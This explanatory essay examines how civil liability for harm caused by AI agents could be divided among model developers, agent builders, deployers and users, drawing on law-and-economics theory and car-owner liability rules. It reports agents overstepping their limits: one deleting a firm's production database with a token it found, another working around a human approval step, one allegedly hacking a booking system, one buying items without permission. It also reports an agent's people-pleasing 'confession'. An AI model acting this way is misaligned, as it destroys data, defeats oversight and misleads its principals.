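# Who pays when an AI agent causes harm: dividing liability among model developers, agent builders and deployers

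## The firms behind an AI agent and the basic rules of civil liability

Civil liability makes one person or firm pay another for harm. It differs from criminal law, which punishes, and from regulation, which can fine a company or order it to stop. An AI agent complicates civil liability because several firms are usually involved. One trained the model, another built the agent on that model, and a third deployed the agent. The agent cannot pay, since it is not a legal person and owns nothing. Compensation has to come from one of those firms or from the individual who gave the agent its task, and if none of them is liable, the victim bears the loss.

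Courts have barely begun to divide such losses. In September 2026, Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, was preparing to sell shares to the public. Reuters' *Anthropic Says Rogue AI Agents Pose Uncertain Legal Risk For Company* (2026) reported the company's warning of possibly vast and unknown legal exposure if its agents went rogue. *Anthropic Flags AI Agent Liability Risks as OpenAI Faces Hacking Lawsuit* (Kovacs, 2026) covered the same warning and a lawsuit against OpenAI over attacks by its agents.

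### What makes software an agent

There is no agreed definition of an AI agent. In the spring of 2026, Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), a government agency, convened more than 20 people from law firms, universities, government and technology companies to study how private law applies to AI agents. The resulting discussion paper, *Legal Responsibility for AI Agents* (2026), describes an agent as software that plans, makes choices and acts over several steps to reach a goal that a user has set. A large language model does the planning, and tools, usually ordinary code, carry out actions such as searching the web, changing a record or sending a command to another program through an API (application programming interface).

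Autonomy matters for liability because an agent can act without a person approving each step. An approver's carelessness is an obvious place to look for fault, but if a person sees only the result, perhaps nobody chose the step that did the damage. Planning adds to the difficulty, since an agent that meets an obstacle will often try another route, possibly one that no one considered. IMDA's working group heard of an agent that had fixed a bug in a company's software and needed approval for the release from the head of engineering, who was off work in another time zone. The agent found a way around the approval step and released the fix.

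Unlike a chatbot, an agent uses tools, so its mistakes take effect directly, whereas a chatbot's bad answer does harm only if someone acts on it. Axios' *Making companies liable could rein in runaway AI* gives a small example from Australia, where a user asked an agent for a place in a sold-out fitness class. The agent allegedly hacked the booking system and removed someone else from the class.

### Who controls what

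The model developer, at the start of the chain, chooses the training data and method, tests the model for dangerous behaviour and adds safeguards against unsafe output. It knows little about how people will later use or prompt the model, or which data and tools they will connect to it. After release, the developer can cut off a customer if it serves the model through its own API, but not if it has published the model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) for download.

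A tool provider supplies something an agent can use, such as a payment service or a database. It decides which commands the tool accepts and what credentials each command needs, but does not know when or why an agent will call the tool.

The agent builder, which IMDA calls the system provider, turns the model into an agent. It writes the standing instructions, picks the tools, sets the order of steps and decides where the agent must stop for human approval. It takes much of the model's underlying behaviour as given, and it cannot see how much a customer will rely on the product or how good the customer's data is.

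The deployer is the business that uses the agent for its own purposes. It chooses the agent's job and what the agent may read, write or delete on its systems, but it usually cannot inspect the design of what it bought. The user, often one of the deployer's employees, gives the instruction, watches the work and approves steps when the product requires it. The third party has no contract with any of these firms and has almost no control over the agent.

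Firms further along this chain know more about the agent's particular use but have less power to change its basic behaviour. Members of IMDA's group disagreed about what model developers should therefore have to do. Some would ask them only to guard against general risks, such as invented facts, data leaks and weakness to hostile prompts, because nobody can anticipate every use of a general-purpose model. Others thought developers should build in strong safeguards and pass on what they know to the firms downstream, because they have the most control over the base model. The group included employees of OpenAI, Google and Meta, and the paper does not record who took which side. The paper acknowledges that control may shift toward the model developer when agents are built on the most advanced models.

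One firm can hold several of these roles. Anthropic trains Claude and sells Claude Code, a coding agent that runs on it, so for a Claude Code customer the model developer and the agent builder are the same company. A bank that builds an agent for its own staff is both agent builder and deployer.

### The PocketOS incident

On Friday 24 April 2026, a coding agent deleted the production database of PocketOS, a small company whose software car rental businesses use to handle reservations, payments and vehicles. The database held the live records those businesses depended on. PocketOS's founder, Jer Crane, published an account the next day (Crane, in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*). The agent was Cursor, made by Anysphere and running on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. It was doing a routine task in the staging environment, a test copy of the software that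 customers do not use, when it hit a credential mismatch. It then found an API token (a string of characters that works as a password between programs) in an unrelated file and used it to send Railway, the cloud company that hosted PocketOS's data, a command that deleted the storage volume holding the production database. By Crane's count, the deletion took nine seconds. Crane had created the token to add and remove web domains, but it gave access to every function of the account.

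On Saturday morning drivers arrived to collect cars, and the rental firms had no record of who they were. The backups seemed to have been lost along with the database, so PocketOS restored a three-month-old copy, and Crane spent the day helping customers rebuild bookings from payment histories, calendars and emails. Railway recovered the data on Sunday. *'Rogue' AI agent went haywire at tech company* (Leib, 2026) quotes its chief executive, Jake Cooper, as confirming that his team restored the data 30 minutes after connecting with Crane. The remaining losses to claim for were about two days of disruption and the labour of repairing it.

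The AI Incident Database, a public catalogue of AI failures, lists PocketOS as the deployer and Cursor as the developer. The incident involved more parties than these two, and nearly all of them could have taken some precaution.

| Party | Role | Precaution open to it |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Model developer | Train and test the model to stop and ask when a credential fails |
| Anysphere (Cursor) | Agent builder | Block destructive commands in software until a person approves |
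| Railway | Tool provider | Delay deletions sent through the API; make token powers plain |
| PocketOS | Deployer | Keep the production key out of the agent's reach; keep a backup with another host |
| Person who set the task | User | Require approval of each command, since nine seconds is too short to intervene |
| Car rental firms | Customers of PocketOS, third parties to the rest | Keep their own copy of upcoming bookings |
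| Drivers | Third parties | None |

Railway fits its role a little loosely, because PocketOS had not connected Railway to the agent for this task. Accounts differ on how the agent got the token. In a statement to ABC News, Cooper described a "rogue customer AI" that someone had "granted" a token with full permissions. Crane wrote that the agent went looking for the token and found it, and Railway's own engineer, Abdelwahab, wrote the same in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*. The difference matters because a deployer authorises more by giving an agent a token than by leaving one in a file.

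Crane and Railway also disagree about the token's powers. Crane complained that Railway offered no way to limit a token and gave no warning of what this one could do. Abdelwahab replied that narrower tokens existed, but admitted that the sign-up steps did not make the right choice obvious. But the standard tokens Abdelwahab listed differ in which account, workspace, project or environment they cover, not in which types of command they allow. A token for managing the live site's domains might still have been able to delete its data, so choosing a narrower token might not have protected PocketOS's data.

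Railway's weakest point is probably that its API deleted data immediately, while its dashboard held deletions for 48 hours so that customers could undo them. This gap had already caused another customer to lose a volume on 13 April, eleven days before the PocketOS incident, which weakens Railway's position. In the support thread about that loss, *Postgress volume lost* (2026), a Railway employee explained that the API's documentation described such deletions as permanent. That published warning helps Railway. Within days of the PocketOS incident, Railway extended the 48-hour delay to the API.

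The case against Cursor rests partly on its marketing. Crane quotes its documentation as promising guardrails that can stop commands which would destroy production environments. The post also reproduces the agent's reply when Crane asked for an explanation, including the line "I violated every principle I was given". This reply, which newspapers called a confession, is poor evidence because, as Live Science's *'I violated every principle I was given'* explains, such systems generate text from patterns in their training data and the conversation, and they tend to please the person asking. The rule the agent cited against itself also covered destructive commands in git, a program for tracking versions of code, but the deletion was not a git command. Railway's published record of the command is much stronger evidence. Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database*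 (2026) reported seeing no statement from Cursor or Anthropic about their part in the deletion.

PC Gamer's *Here we go again* reports that Crane conceded that keeping a production key on PocketOS's computer was a mistake. It also reports Crane's defence that a driver who pays for airbags that turn out not to exist is not to blame for their absence just because the driver had an accident. The danger was already public knowledge, which counts equally against PocketOS and the firms that sold to it. An agent from Replit, another coding platform, had deleted a customer's production data in July 2025, and Fortune (2025) reported the loss and the safeguards that Replit added afterwards. Crane wrote that PocketOS had contacted lawyers, but no lawsuit over the deletion appears to have become public.

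### From contract to tort

Rental firms seeking compensation for what they lost that Saturday would look first at their contracts. Contract law enforces promises that the parties made to each other, so a contract ordinarily binds only those who agreed to it, and only they can enforce it. Lawyers call this privity. A rental firm can sue PocketOS under its subscription, and PocketOS can sue Railway or Anysphere under their terms of service, subject to whatever limits those documents contain. But the rental firm cannot enforce what Railway promised to PocketOS, and a driver whose only contract is with the rental firm cannot enforce any of the software contracts. Privity also protects outsiders, since a disclaimer in Cursor's terms does not bind a driver who never accepted them. To sue a firm with which they have no contract, drivers and rental firms need tort law, the law of civil wrongs other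 than breach of contract.

The most common tort is negligence, which makes a person or firm liable for harm caused by a failure to take reasonable care. The claimant must show that the defendant owed it a duty of care, breached that duty, and so caused a loss that was not too remote. A rental firm might argue that Railway was careless to let one API command destroy a live database when its own dashboard gave users 48 hours to reverse a deletion.

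Under strict liability, a claimant does not have to prove carelessness. Anysphere could not escape liability by showing that it had tested Cursor thoroughly, although the claimant would still have to prove that the agent caused the loss, and often that something was defective. An old example is the English case of *Rylands v Fletcher* (1868), in which a landowner had to pay after water from his reservoir burst into a neighbour's mine. Some members of IMDA's group thought an agent's unexpected behaviour resembled the escaping water, while others were wary of classing agents as dangerous things.

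Product liability holds makers and sellers responsible for harm caused by defects in their products, and it is often strict. Crane's remark about airbags is an informal argument of this kind, that Cursor lacked a safety feature its maker had advertised. Vicarious liability holds one party responsible for the wrongs of another who acts for it, as an employer is for an employee. If a PocketOS engineer had carelessly wiped the database during working hours, PocketOS would have been liable for the engineer's negligence. It is contested whether a similar rule applies when an AI agent does the engineer's work.

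Under nearly all of these rules, the claimant must also prove causation, usually by showing that the loss would not have happened without the defendant's failing or the product's defect. In the PocketOS incident, this test does not single out one firm, because a delay on API deletions, a hard stop in Cursor or a key kept elsewhere would each have prevented the loss. Causation is harder to prove when the fault lies inside the model, because an outsider cannot easily show what in the training led to the deletion. Anat Lior, a law professor at Drexel University, told Axios that courts can sometimes manage without such evidence and may, for example, infer fault from the mere fact that a self-driving car ran a red light.

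A rental firm that lost only staff time and business would face a further obstacle in negligence. Common-law courts are reluctant to award damages for pure economic loss, which is financial loss that does not follow from injury to a person or damage to property. Much of the harm that a software agent can do is of this kind, unless courts come to treat deleted data as damaged property.

Suppose a rental firm overcame these obstacles and won $50,000 against Railway and Anysphere together. Under joint and several liability, it could collect the whole sum from either company. If Railway paid, it could bring a claim for contribution against Anysphere to recover the share that matched Anysphere's responsibility. An indemnity is a duty, often contractual, to cover another party's liability. If PocketOS had promised to indemnify Anysphere for claims arising from PocketOS's use of Cursor, Anysphere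 could pass its share on to PocketOS, a small business that had itself lost its data.

### What a good allocation is for

Lawyers judge these outcomes mainly by whether they compensate victims and prevent harm. IMDA's group added accountability and room for innovation. Compensation means restoring the victim, as far as money can, to its position before the harm. This requires a defendant whom the victim can find, sue without ruinous expense, and expect to be able to pay. Prevention requires a defendant who could have done something about the harm, and that may not be the one with the money. As Axios puts the argument, a company that expects to bear the cost of harm has a financial reason to look for risks and build protections before release. A rule that sent every claim over the lost bookings to Anthropic would suit a driver or a rental firm seeking a solvent defendant. But unless Anthropic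 could recover from the others, the rule would give Railway no reason to delay its deletions and PocketOS no reason to move its keys.

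## How the choice of who pays changes spending on safety

Economists who study accident law usually judge a liability rule by the sum of what everyone spends on precautions and the harm still expected despite them. The best rule minimizes this sum. That rarely means preventing every accident, because the last few may cost more to prevent than the damage they do. The sum doesn't reflect who bears the loss, so compensation needs separate attention.

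In a hypothetical example, an agent has a 1% chance each year of causing a $1,000,000 loss to third parties, so the expected loss is $10,000 a year. The model developer, the agent builder and the deployer can each take one precaution, and each precaution lowers the chance by a fixed amount, whatever the other firms do.

| Firm | Yearly cost of its precaution | Cut in the chance of loss | Expected loss avoided |
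|---|---|---|---|
| Model developer | $1,500 | 0.4 points | $4,000 |
| Agent builder | $900 | 0.3 points | $3,000 |
| Deployer | $500 | 0.2 points | $2,000 |

Every precaution is worth taking. If all three firms act, they spend $2,900 and the chance of harm falls to 0.1%, which leaves an expected loss of $1,000 and a total of $3,900, compared with $10,000 if none acts. The example assumes that each firm knows these figures and minimises its own expected costs. How strongly real firms respond to liability would have to be measured.

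### The Hand formula

Negligence law includes a similar comparison. The classic statement comes from *United States v. Carroll Towing Co* (1947), a decision by the Second Circuit, a federal appeals court, about a barge that sank with its cargo in New York harbour in January 1944. A tug's deckhand and another company's harbourmaster had adjusted the mooring lines badly. The barge broke loose and drifted into a tanker, whose propeller made a hole in it. Nearby tugs had pumps that could have kept it afloat, but nobody was aboard to notice the leak because the barge's attendant had left 21 hours before it broke loose.

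Judge Learned Hand had to decide whether the barge's owner had also been careless. He wrote that an owner's duty depends on the probability that the barge will break away (P), the gravity of the resulting injury (L) and the burden of adequate precautions (B). The owner is liable if B is less than P multiplied by L. Hand put no numbers into the formula, and he accepted that a barge "must not be the bargee's prison". But he held that in a crowded wartime harbour the owner should have had an attendant aboard during daylight working hours. The owner therefore bore a third of the loss from the sinking, and the two companies whose men had handled the lines bore a third each. Those companies bore all the damage from the collision, which an attendant could not have prevented.

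Economists apply the formula to one precaution at a time, with P as the amount by which that precaution would reduce the chance of harm. In the example, the developer's B of $1,500 is less than its PL of $4,000 (0.4% of $1,000,000), so a developer that skips the precaution is negligent. The same is true of the builder and the deployer. Using the whole 1% for P would be a mistake, because a court could then find a firm negligent for refusing to spend $9,000 on a precaution that hardly reduced the risk.

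If courts set these standards correctly, a negligence rule produces the best possible total, $3,900. Each firm takes its precaution because doing so frees it from liability. No firm is then negligent, so victims bear the remaining $1,000 a year.

Some harm from agents seems hard to avoid. Haykel (2025), in *The Stick, the Carrot, and the Net*, a report for the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, describes how OpenAI's agent Operator spent $31.43 of a reporter's money on eggs without permission. OpenAI had built in safeguards against unauthorised irreversible actions, but they failed. Haykel concludes that agents may do harm even when nobody was grossly negligent in designing them. A victim who has to prove carelessness may recover nothing in such a case.

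### Choosing who pays under strict liability

Strict liability still leaves open which party should pay. In *The Costs of Accidents* (1970), the legal scholar Guido Calabresi proposed the cheapest cost avoider, the party that can prevent the harm at the lowest cost. The Federalist Society's *Best Cost Avoider* illustrates this with a factory whose pollution drives a household from its home. The factory should pay if it can install a filter for less than it would cost the household to move, and the household should pay if moving is cheaper.

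One attraction of this approach is that a judge does not have to decide how much care was enough. Hirschoff and Calabresi (1972), in *Toward a Test for Strict Liability in Torts*, propose that the court instead identify the party best placed to compare the cost of accidents with the cost of avoiding them, and to act on that comparison. That party is then liable, so it makes the comparison with its own money at stake.

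In the example, the deployer can reduce risk most cheaply, at $2,500 per percentage point, compared with $3,000 for the builder and $3,750 for the developer. Yet holding only the deployer strictly liable gives a worse result than holding only the builder or only the developer strictly liable. The deployer takes its $500 precaution, the other two firms do nothing, and the total cost is $8,500.

| Rule, with no bargaining | Firms that take precautions | Cost of precautions | Expected loss | Total | Who bears the expected loss |
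|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No liability | None | $0 | $10,000 | $10,000 | Victims |
| Strict liability, deployer alone | Deployer | $500 | $8,000 | $8,500 | Deployer |
| Strict liability, builder alone | Builder | $900 | $7,000 | $7,900 | Builder |
| Strict liability, developer alone | Developer | $1,500 | $6,000 | $7,500 | Developer |
| Strict liability in equal thirds | Builder and deployer | $1,400 | $5,000 | $6,400 | The three firms |
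| Negligence, correct standards | All three | $2,900 | $1,000 | $3,900 | Victims |

Calabresi's idea works best when one party's precaution makes the others' unnecessary, as when a factory installs a filter and its neighbors no longer need to move. In hindsight, the PocketOS deletion looks like such a case, since any one of several precautions would have been enough. But firms don't know in advance which failure will occur, and precautions at different layers catch different failures. Firms' actual decisions are probably closer to the example, where the benefits of the three precautions add up.

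Dividing the loss into equal thirds makes more firms liable but gives each one less reason to prevent harm. The developer's precaution costs $1,500 and avoids $4,000 of expected loss. Because the developer pays only a third of any loss, the precaution saves it only $1,333, so it will not take it.

Unequal shares can do better. The developer takes its precaution if its share is above 37.5%, the builder if its share is above 30% and the deployer if its share is above 25%. These thresholds add up to 92.5%, so a split of 40%, 32% and 28% would lead all three to take precautions. The total would be $3,900, as under negligence, and victims would be compensated in full. But a court would have to know what each precaution costs and achieves, just as it would to set standards of care.

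A suitable split does not always exist. If the developer's precaution cost $2,000, it would still be well worth taking, but the developer would need a share above 50%. The thresholds would then add up to 105%, so the firms would have to pay more in total than the victims had lost. *A Simple Model of Efficient Tort* (1998) covers rules under which some parties pay more than the whole cost of an accident, and treats them as punitive damages.

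### What contracts can repair

These totals assume that the firms do not bargain with each other. *The Problem of Social Cost* (Coase, 1960) made bargaining central to the subject. Its main example was a rancher whose cattle stray onto a neighbour's land and eat the crops. Coase argued that the harm in such cases is reciprocal, because protecting the farmer's crops means less meat, whereas economists had usually seen one party harming another who needs protection. Similarly, an agent that stops for approval at every step is safer but does less work for its deployer.

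Suppose a farmer spends $10 on cultivating a field and gets a crop worth $12, a profit of $2. A rancher's cattle destroy $3 worth of the crop, and the law makes the rancher pay for it. The farmer still makes $2, but both do better if the rancher pays the farmer between $2 and $3 to leave the field empty. The farmer then earns more than the field would have brought in, and the rancher pays less than the damage. Coase concluded that if such bargains cost nothing to make, the parties will put the land to its most valuable use whichever of them is liable, and liability will affect only how much money each ends up with.

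If the three firms can make contracts at no cost, all of them will take precautions even when the deployer alone is strictly liable. The developer's precaution saves the deployer $4,000 and costs the developer $1,500, so both gain if the deployer pays the developer an amount between those sums to take it. The deployer can make a similar deal with the builder for between $900 and $3,000. With all three firms taking precautions, the total falls from $8,500 to $3,900. If the developer were liable instead, it would pay the other two to take precautions, and the total would again be $3,900. In practice, such payments would mostly be hidden in the price of a licence.

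This result does not extend to strangers. Shavell (1980) points out in *Strict Liability versus Negligence* that a potential injurer would find it very difficult to reach an agreement with each of its potential victims. If no firm were liable, the people the agent might harm would have to find one another and pay for the precautions themselves. So even if contracts between the firms worked perfectly, the law would still have to put the loss on at least one firm.

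Contracts between firms also fail when a buyer cannot judge what it is buying. The economist Shavell gave the example of restaurants. If diners know each restaurant's risk of food poisoning, a dirty kitchen loses customers, so the owner has reason to clean it even without liability. If diners know only the average risk, a careful restaurant cannot charge more than a careless one, and standards stay low. A deployer is in much the same position as the diners in the second case if it knows that agents sometimes delete databases but not which products do it most.

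A deployer that pays a developer directly for more safety testing takes a risk if it cannot check that the testing took place. The deployer can instead contract for the developer to bear 40% of any loss, which gives the developer a reason to do the testing even if no one checks.

Zhang and Xu (2026), in *Delegation Rights*, modelled some of these difficulties for agents that operate a user's account on a platform such as a shop or social network. The user, the agent's provider and the platform each invest before they know everything that could go wrong, so no contract can cover every problem. If users may bring in any agent, the provider invests too little in safety, because part of the harm falls on the platform and on other people. They propose guaranteeing access only to agents that meet verifiable safety requirements. The paper's simulations use assumed values, so they illustrate the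 mechanism but don't measure the size of the shortfall.

### How much the agent is used

A driver can reduce accidents by driving more carefully or by driving less, which economists call reducing the activity level. *Negligence and Insufficient Activity* observes that courts deciding a negligence claim look at the driver's speed but not at whether the mileage was worthwhile. Shavell showed in 1980 that a careful driver who will not have to pay for accidents therefore has no reason to consider them when deciding whether to drive. Under strict liability, the same driver pays for the expected harm from each extra mile, and so drives only when the trip is worth it.

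Let *x* be the injurer's care, *y* the amount of the activity, *a(x, y)* the injurer's benefit after paying for care, and *l(x)* the expected harm per unit of activity. Society is best off when *a(x, y) − y·l(x)* is as large as possible. An injurer under strict liability pays for all the harm, and so maximises this expression. An injurer who meets the negligence standard pays for none of the harm, and so chooses *y* to maximise *a(x, y)* alone, which leads to too much of the activity.

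For a business the effect works through prices. In the example, each agent still causes $1,000 of expected harm a year after all three firms have taken care. Suppliers add that $1,000 to the price under strict liability but not under negligence. A business for which the agent is worth $600 a year more than it costs to supply, precautions included, will therefore buy it under negligence. The business gains up to $600, while third parties lose $1,000. If 10,000 businesses do the same, the net loss to society is $4 million a year, even though every firm has been careful. Since software is cheap to copy, the number of agents can grow much faster than the number of cars or taxis.

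A court that cannot control the activity level can partly compensate by demanding more care than the Hand formula requires, because extra care makes the activity less attractive. Shavell found that the best negligence standard is usually higher for this reason. Courts could also apply strict liability more widely. American courts generally reserve it for activities that are both dangerous and uncommon, and Shavell (2018) criticises this restriction in *The Mistaken Restriction of Strict Liability to Uncommon Activities*. If courts treated agents this way, strict liability would become harder to apply as agents became common, which is when their total harm would likely be greatest.

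In Shavell's model, all the benefits of an activity go to the injurer and its customers. But if agents also benefit people who pay nothing for them, through cheaper goods or faster research, charging the suppliers for all the harm could leave society with too few agents.

### The victim's care and the user's

Strict liability can also make victims less careful, because someone who expects full compensation for every loss has no financial reason to avoid one. The usual correction is a defence of contributory negligence, under which a careless victim loses the claim. Pedestrians then look before they cross, but they still walk too much, because they do not bear the cost of accidents that happen even when everyone is careful. Shavell proved that when injurer and victim are strangers, no liability rule based on care and harm can get both parties' activity levels right, because each would have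 to bear the whole loss and they cannot both do so. Negligence combined with a tax on the injurer's activity could get both levels right.

The same problem arises with a product's owner. If the maker of a power mower must pay for every injury to an owner who mows carefully, the owner has no reason to mow less often. Similarly, an agent's deployer decides how many tasks to give it and what it can access. If Anysphere had been required to cover all of PocketOS's losses, regardless of PocketOS's own carelessness, PocketOS would have had less reason to move its keys or keep a backup with another host. Fully compensating the drivers who came to collect their cars would not have weakened care in this way, because they could have done nothing to prevent their losses. Concern about weakening care is therefore a much better argument against fully compensating deployers than against fully compensating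 third parties.

### A deployer that cannot pay

A firm that is liable for more than it owns may not take the care that the law intends. Shavell (1986), in *The Judgment Proof Problem*, gives the example of an injurer with assets of $30,000, which loses the same amount whether it is liable for $30,000 or $100,000. It therefore takes too little care, and it may also enter risky businesses that it would avoid if it had to pay for all the harm.

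Suppose the deployer in the example has only $100,000 and is the only party liable, under strict liability. Its precaution costs $500 and lowers its chance of losing that $100,000 by 0.2 percentage points, which saves it $200 on average. The deployer therefore skips the precaution, and the total expected cost rises from $8,500 to $10,000. If the loss occurs, the victims recover a tenth of what they lost.

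Even if contracts cost nothing to make, the deployer will no longer pay for the developer's precaution, which costs $1,500 but is now worth only $400 to the deployer. Coase's result therefore depends on the liable firm being able to pay damages. So a developer and a builder could gain by leaving all the liability with a deployer that has few assets.

Shavell found that negligence gives injurers with few assets a stronger incentive to take care than strict liability does, because care removes their liability altogether instead of only making a payment less likely. If the other firms do nothing, a careless deployer under negligence faces a 1% chance each year of losing its $100,000 in assets, an average loss of $1,000 a year. It can avoid that liability by spending $500 on its precaution, so it has reason to do so.

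But this advantage is easily lost. Once the developer and builder have taken their precautions, the chance of a loss with a careless deployer is only 0.3%. Carelessness then costs the deployer an average of $300 a year, so it goes back to not spending the $500 on precautions. The total is $5,400.

In Shavell's model, a careless injurer pays for every accident, even those that care would not have prevented. If the victim must prove that the deployer's precaution would have prevented the loss, carelessness costs the deployer only $200, the same as under strict liability. *On the Judgment Proof Problem* adds that the result depends on care taking effort rather than money. If care costs money, as most safety work on agents does, strict liability produces more care than negligence.

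One remedy Shavell discusses is to make another party liable too, if it has assets and can influence what the injurer does. In the equal-thirds example with a poor deployer, if each firm owes only its own third, the deployer takes no precaution, the developer still takes none, and the total is $7,900. Under joint and several liability, the developer and builder must also cover what the deployer cannot pay, so each bears $450,000 of a $1,000,000 loss. The developer's precaution is then worth $1,800 to the firm, so the developer takes that precaution. The total falls to $5,400, below the $6,400 under equal thirds when the deployer can pay. Lawmakers can also require firms to hold a minimum of assets or insurance, but Shavell (2005), in *Minimum asset requirements and compulsory liability insurance*, warns that such requirements can keep out some firms that ought to take part.

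### When courts cannot see the developer's care

Negligence gave the best total because courts knew what each firm had done. A court can usually find out whether a deployer kept a backup, but it has a much harder time telling whether a developer tested its model well enough, or whether different training would have stopped the agent. If courts never detect the developer's carelessness, the developer keeps its $1,500. The builder and deployer still take care, and the total is $6,400, of which victims bear $5,000.

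Liability may lead a developer to take care even if courts don't always detect carelessness. If the other firms take care, a careless developer leaves a 0.5% annual chance of a $1,000,000 loss, which is an expected loss of $5,000 a year. If it must pay the whole loss whenever a court detects its carelessness, it will take care as long as it expects detection in more than 30% of cases. Access to a developer's test records could therefore change its behaviour by making detection more likely, even if many claims still failed.

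Strict liability avoids this problem because the court needs to know only that the agent caused the loss. But strict liability on the developer alone gives a total of $7,500, which is worse than a negligence rule under which courts never detect the developer's carelessness. If the developer must compensate every victim but can recover the money from a builder or deployer that failed to take its precaution, all three firms have reason to take precautions, and the total falls to $3,900. Victims are compensated in full, and the developer adds the remaining $1,000 of expected loss to its price.

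This combination works only if the developer can pay, the careless firm can reimburse it, and courts judge the builder's and deployer's care correctly. Even then, if the developer charges every deployer the same amount for the remaining risk, those with harmless uses will pay too much, and those that use agents for dangerous work will pay too little and run too many agents.

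## What car owners and drivers answer for

Some careless drivers have too little money to pay for the harm they cause. Car law usually dealt with this by making the car's owner pay as well. A business that gives an AI agent access to its systems is in some ways like an owner who lends out a car, so the rules on owners are a natural model to consider.

### The driver

Drivers are liable for harm they cause through negligence. Suppose a man borrows a friend's car, runs a red light and hits a pedestrian. She loses $250,000 in medical costs and wages, and a jury values her pain at another $150,000. To recover the $400,000 from the driver, she must prove that his negligence caused her injuries. If she was careless too, she may recover less. In California the jury assigns each party a percentage of the fault, so a pedestrian who was 25% to blame would get $300,000.

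The law doesn't cap what a driver owes, but a victim can collect only what the driver's insurance and own money will cover. California requires only $30,000 of insurance for injury to one person, according to the California Assembly Committee on Insurance's *AB 2361* (2026), an analysis of a car-sharing bill.

For a long time, an owner who let someone else drive was liable for a pedestrian's injuries only if the driver was the owner's employee or agent and was using the car for the owner's business.

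### Ways of reaching the owner

Negligent entrustment makes an owner liable for their own carelessness in choosing the driver. The pedestrian must show that the owner knew, or should have known, that the driver was reckless, unlicensed, drunk or otherwise unfit, and that this unfitness led to the crash. The owner then owes the full loss. An owner who lends a car to a sober friend with a clean record owes nothing under this rule. The rule also applies beyond cars. The Florida House of Representatives' *Dangerous Instrumentality Doctrine* (2019) cites a case in which the retailer K-Mart sold a rifle to a drunk man, who shot his girlfriend. Florida's Supreme Court held that K-Mart could be liable to her.

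In the early twentieth century, American judges developed the family purpose doctrine, which extended the law of employment to parents. If a parent kept a car for the family's use, a child who drove it for pleasure counted as doing the parent's business. In *Boes v. Howell* (1918), the Supreme Court of New Mexico upheld a judgment against a father who had let his two sons drive the family car. The victim had to prove the child's negligence but not the parent's, and the doctrine set no special cap on damages. *The Dangerous Instrumentality Doctrine* (1952), a law review note, links such rulings to the "financially irresponsible" child driver, who could not pay a judgment. The doctrine does not make an owner liable when a friend driving the car hits a pedestrian.

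New York's legislature went further in 1924. Under the current statute, *Negligence in use or operation of vehicle attributable to owner*, an owner is liable for injury and property damage caused by the negligence of anyone driving with the owner's express or implied permission. The victim must prove that the driver was negligent, but the owner is liable even if the owner was careful. The statute doesn't cap this liability, and the owner's insurance policy must cover it. New York Appellate Digest's *Vehicle and Traffic Law 388 (1), Which Imposes Vicarious Liability* reports a 2020 decision in which the court said the statute's purpose is to give injured people a financially responsible, insured person to sue. For that reason, the court refused to let a dead driver's estate use the statute to recover from the owner for the driver's own negligence.

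California also makes owners liable for drivers who have their permission, but *Vehicle Code section 17151* caps that liability at $15,000 for one person's injury or death, $30,000 for several people and $5,000 for property. The caps date from 1967. They do not apply if the driver was the owner's employee or agent, and the owner never owes punitive damages for the driver's conduct. The cap for one person's injury is now half the insurance that the state requires most drivers to carry.

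California sets no such cap for car-sharing platforms such as Turo, which let people rent out their own cars and must take over the owner's liability. Turo told the California Assembly Committee on Insurance in April 2026 that a platform could face unlimited claims even when it had no ability to prevent the accident. Consumer Attorneys of California, a lawyers' group, replied that platforms profit from every rental while leaving responsibility with car owners who often cannot pay for a catastrophic injury. The committee's staff recommended a cap at the platforms' insurance minimum, which was then $45,000 for one person. Companies that supply AI agents to small deployers can expect much the same argument.

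### Florida's dangerous instrumentality doctrine

Florida's courts reached a similar result without a statute. In 1920 the state's Supreme Court held that a car in operation is a "dangerous instrumentality", so an owner who entrusts it to someone else is liable for that person's negligent driving. The court later extended the doctrine to farm tractors in *Rippy v. Shepard*, again reasoning that whoever entrusts the vehicle is best placed to ensure there is money to pay for the damage.

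The victim must still prove that the driver was negligent. But the owner is liable even if the driver ignored the owner's restrictions, unless the disobedience amounted to theft or conversion (treating the car as one's own). The owner is also not liable for a crash caused by a mechanic who has the car for repair.

Florida's legislature later capped owners' liability. Under the Florida Statutes' *Definitions; minimum insurance required* (2024), a private owner who lends a car owes at most $100,000 for one person's injuries, $300,000 per incident and $50,000 for property damage. If the driver has less than $500,000 of insurance, the owner owes up to another $500,000 for economic losses such as wages and medical bills, less whatever the driver or an insurer pays. The caps do not protect an owner who was negligent or most businesses that use their vehicles commercially.

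The doctrine has been hard to apply because judges decide what is dangerous. The dissent in *Rippy* pointed out that courts had included a forklift, which was not a motor vehicle under the statutes, and left out a trailer, which was. One court reasoned that a forklift must qualify because a golf cart did. In 2018 the Florida Supreme Court added a construction loader and held the company that had leased it out liable. The legislature responded the next year by exempting such lessors from liability if the customer shows proof of enough insurance, for example $250,000 for one person's injury. The lessor keeps this protection even if the customer lets the policy lapse. Judges would probably do no better at sorting dangerous AI agents from harmless ones, since an agent's danger depends so much on what it can access.

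### The Graves Amendment

Owner liability was especially costly for companies that rented or leased thousands of cars to strangers. In a 1990 Florida case, a man leased a car and lent it to a friend, who caused a fatal accident. The leasing company was liable, although it had never dealt with the friend.

Congress ended this liability in 2005 with the Graves Amendment, now in the U.S. Code as *Rented or leased motor vehicle safety and responsibility*. It overrides state law that would make a rental or leasing business liable merely "by reason of being the owner" of the vehicle, provided the business was not itself negligent and committed no crime. A company that rents out a car with bad brakes, or rents to a visibly drunk customer, can still be liable. States may still require owners to carry insurance and may hold rental companies liable for failing to do so. The amendment does not change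 the driver's own liability.

Supporters of the amendment argued that a rental company that has done nothing wrong should not pay for a stranger's driving. In economic terms, Congress replaced the company's strict liability with liability for negligence. Rental companies still had a reason to maintain their cars and check licences, but they had one less reason to count the accidents that such care doesn't prevent as a cost of renting out more cars.

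### Keepers in Germany and France

Germany, by contrast, makes the keeper of a vehicle liable for injury and property damage arising from its operation, whether or not anyone was careless, under section 7 of its Road Traffic Act. The keeper is whoever uses the vehicle on their own account and has the control that such use requires, and need not be the legal owner. *Autonomes Fahren* (2026), by the German parliament's research service, explains that force majeure (an extraordinary outside event) is the only general defence, and that faults in a car's automation do not normally qualify. The driver is also liable unless they prove that they took proper care. Insurance is compulsory, and the victim can claim directly from the insurer.

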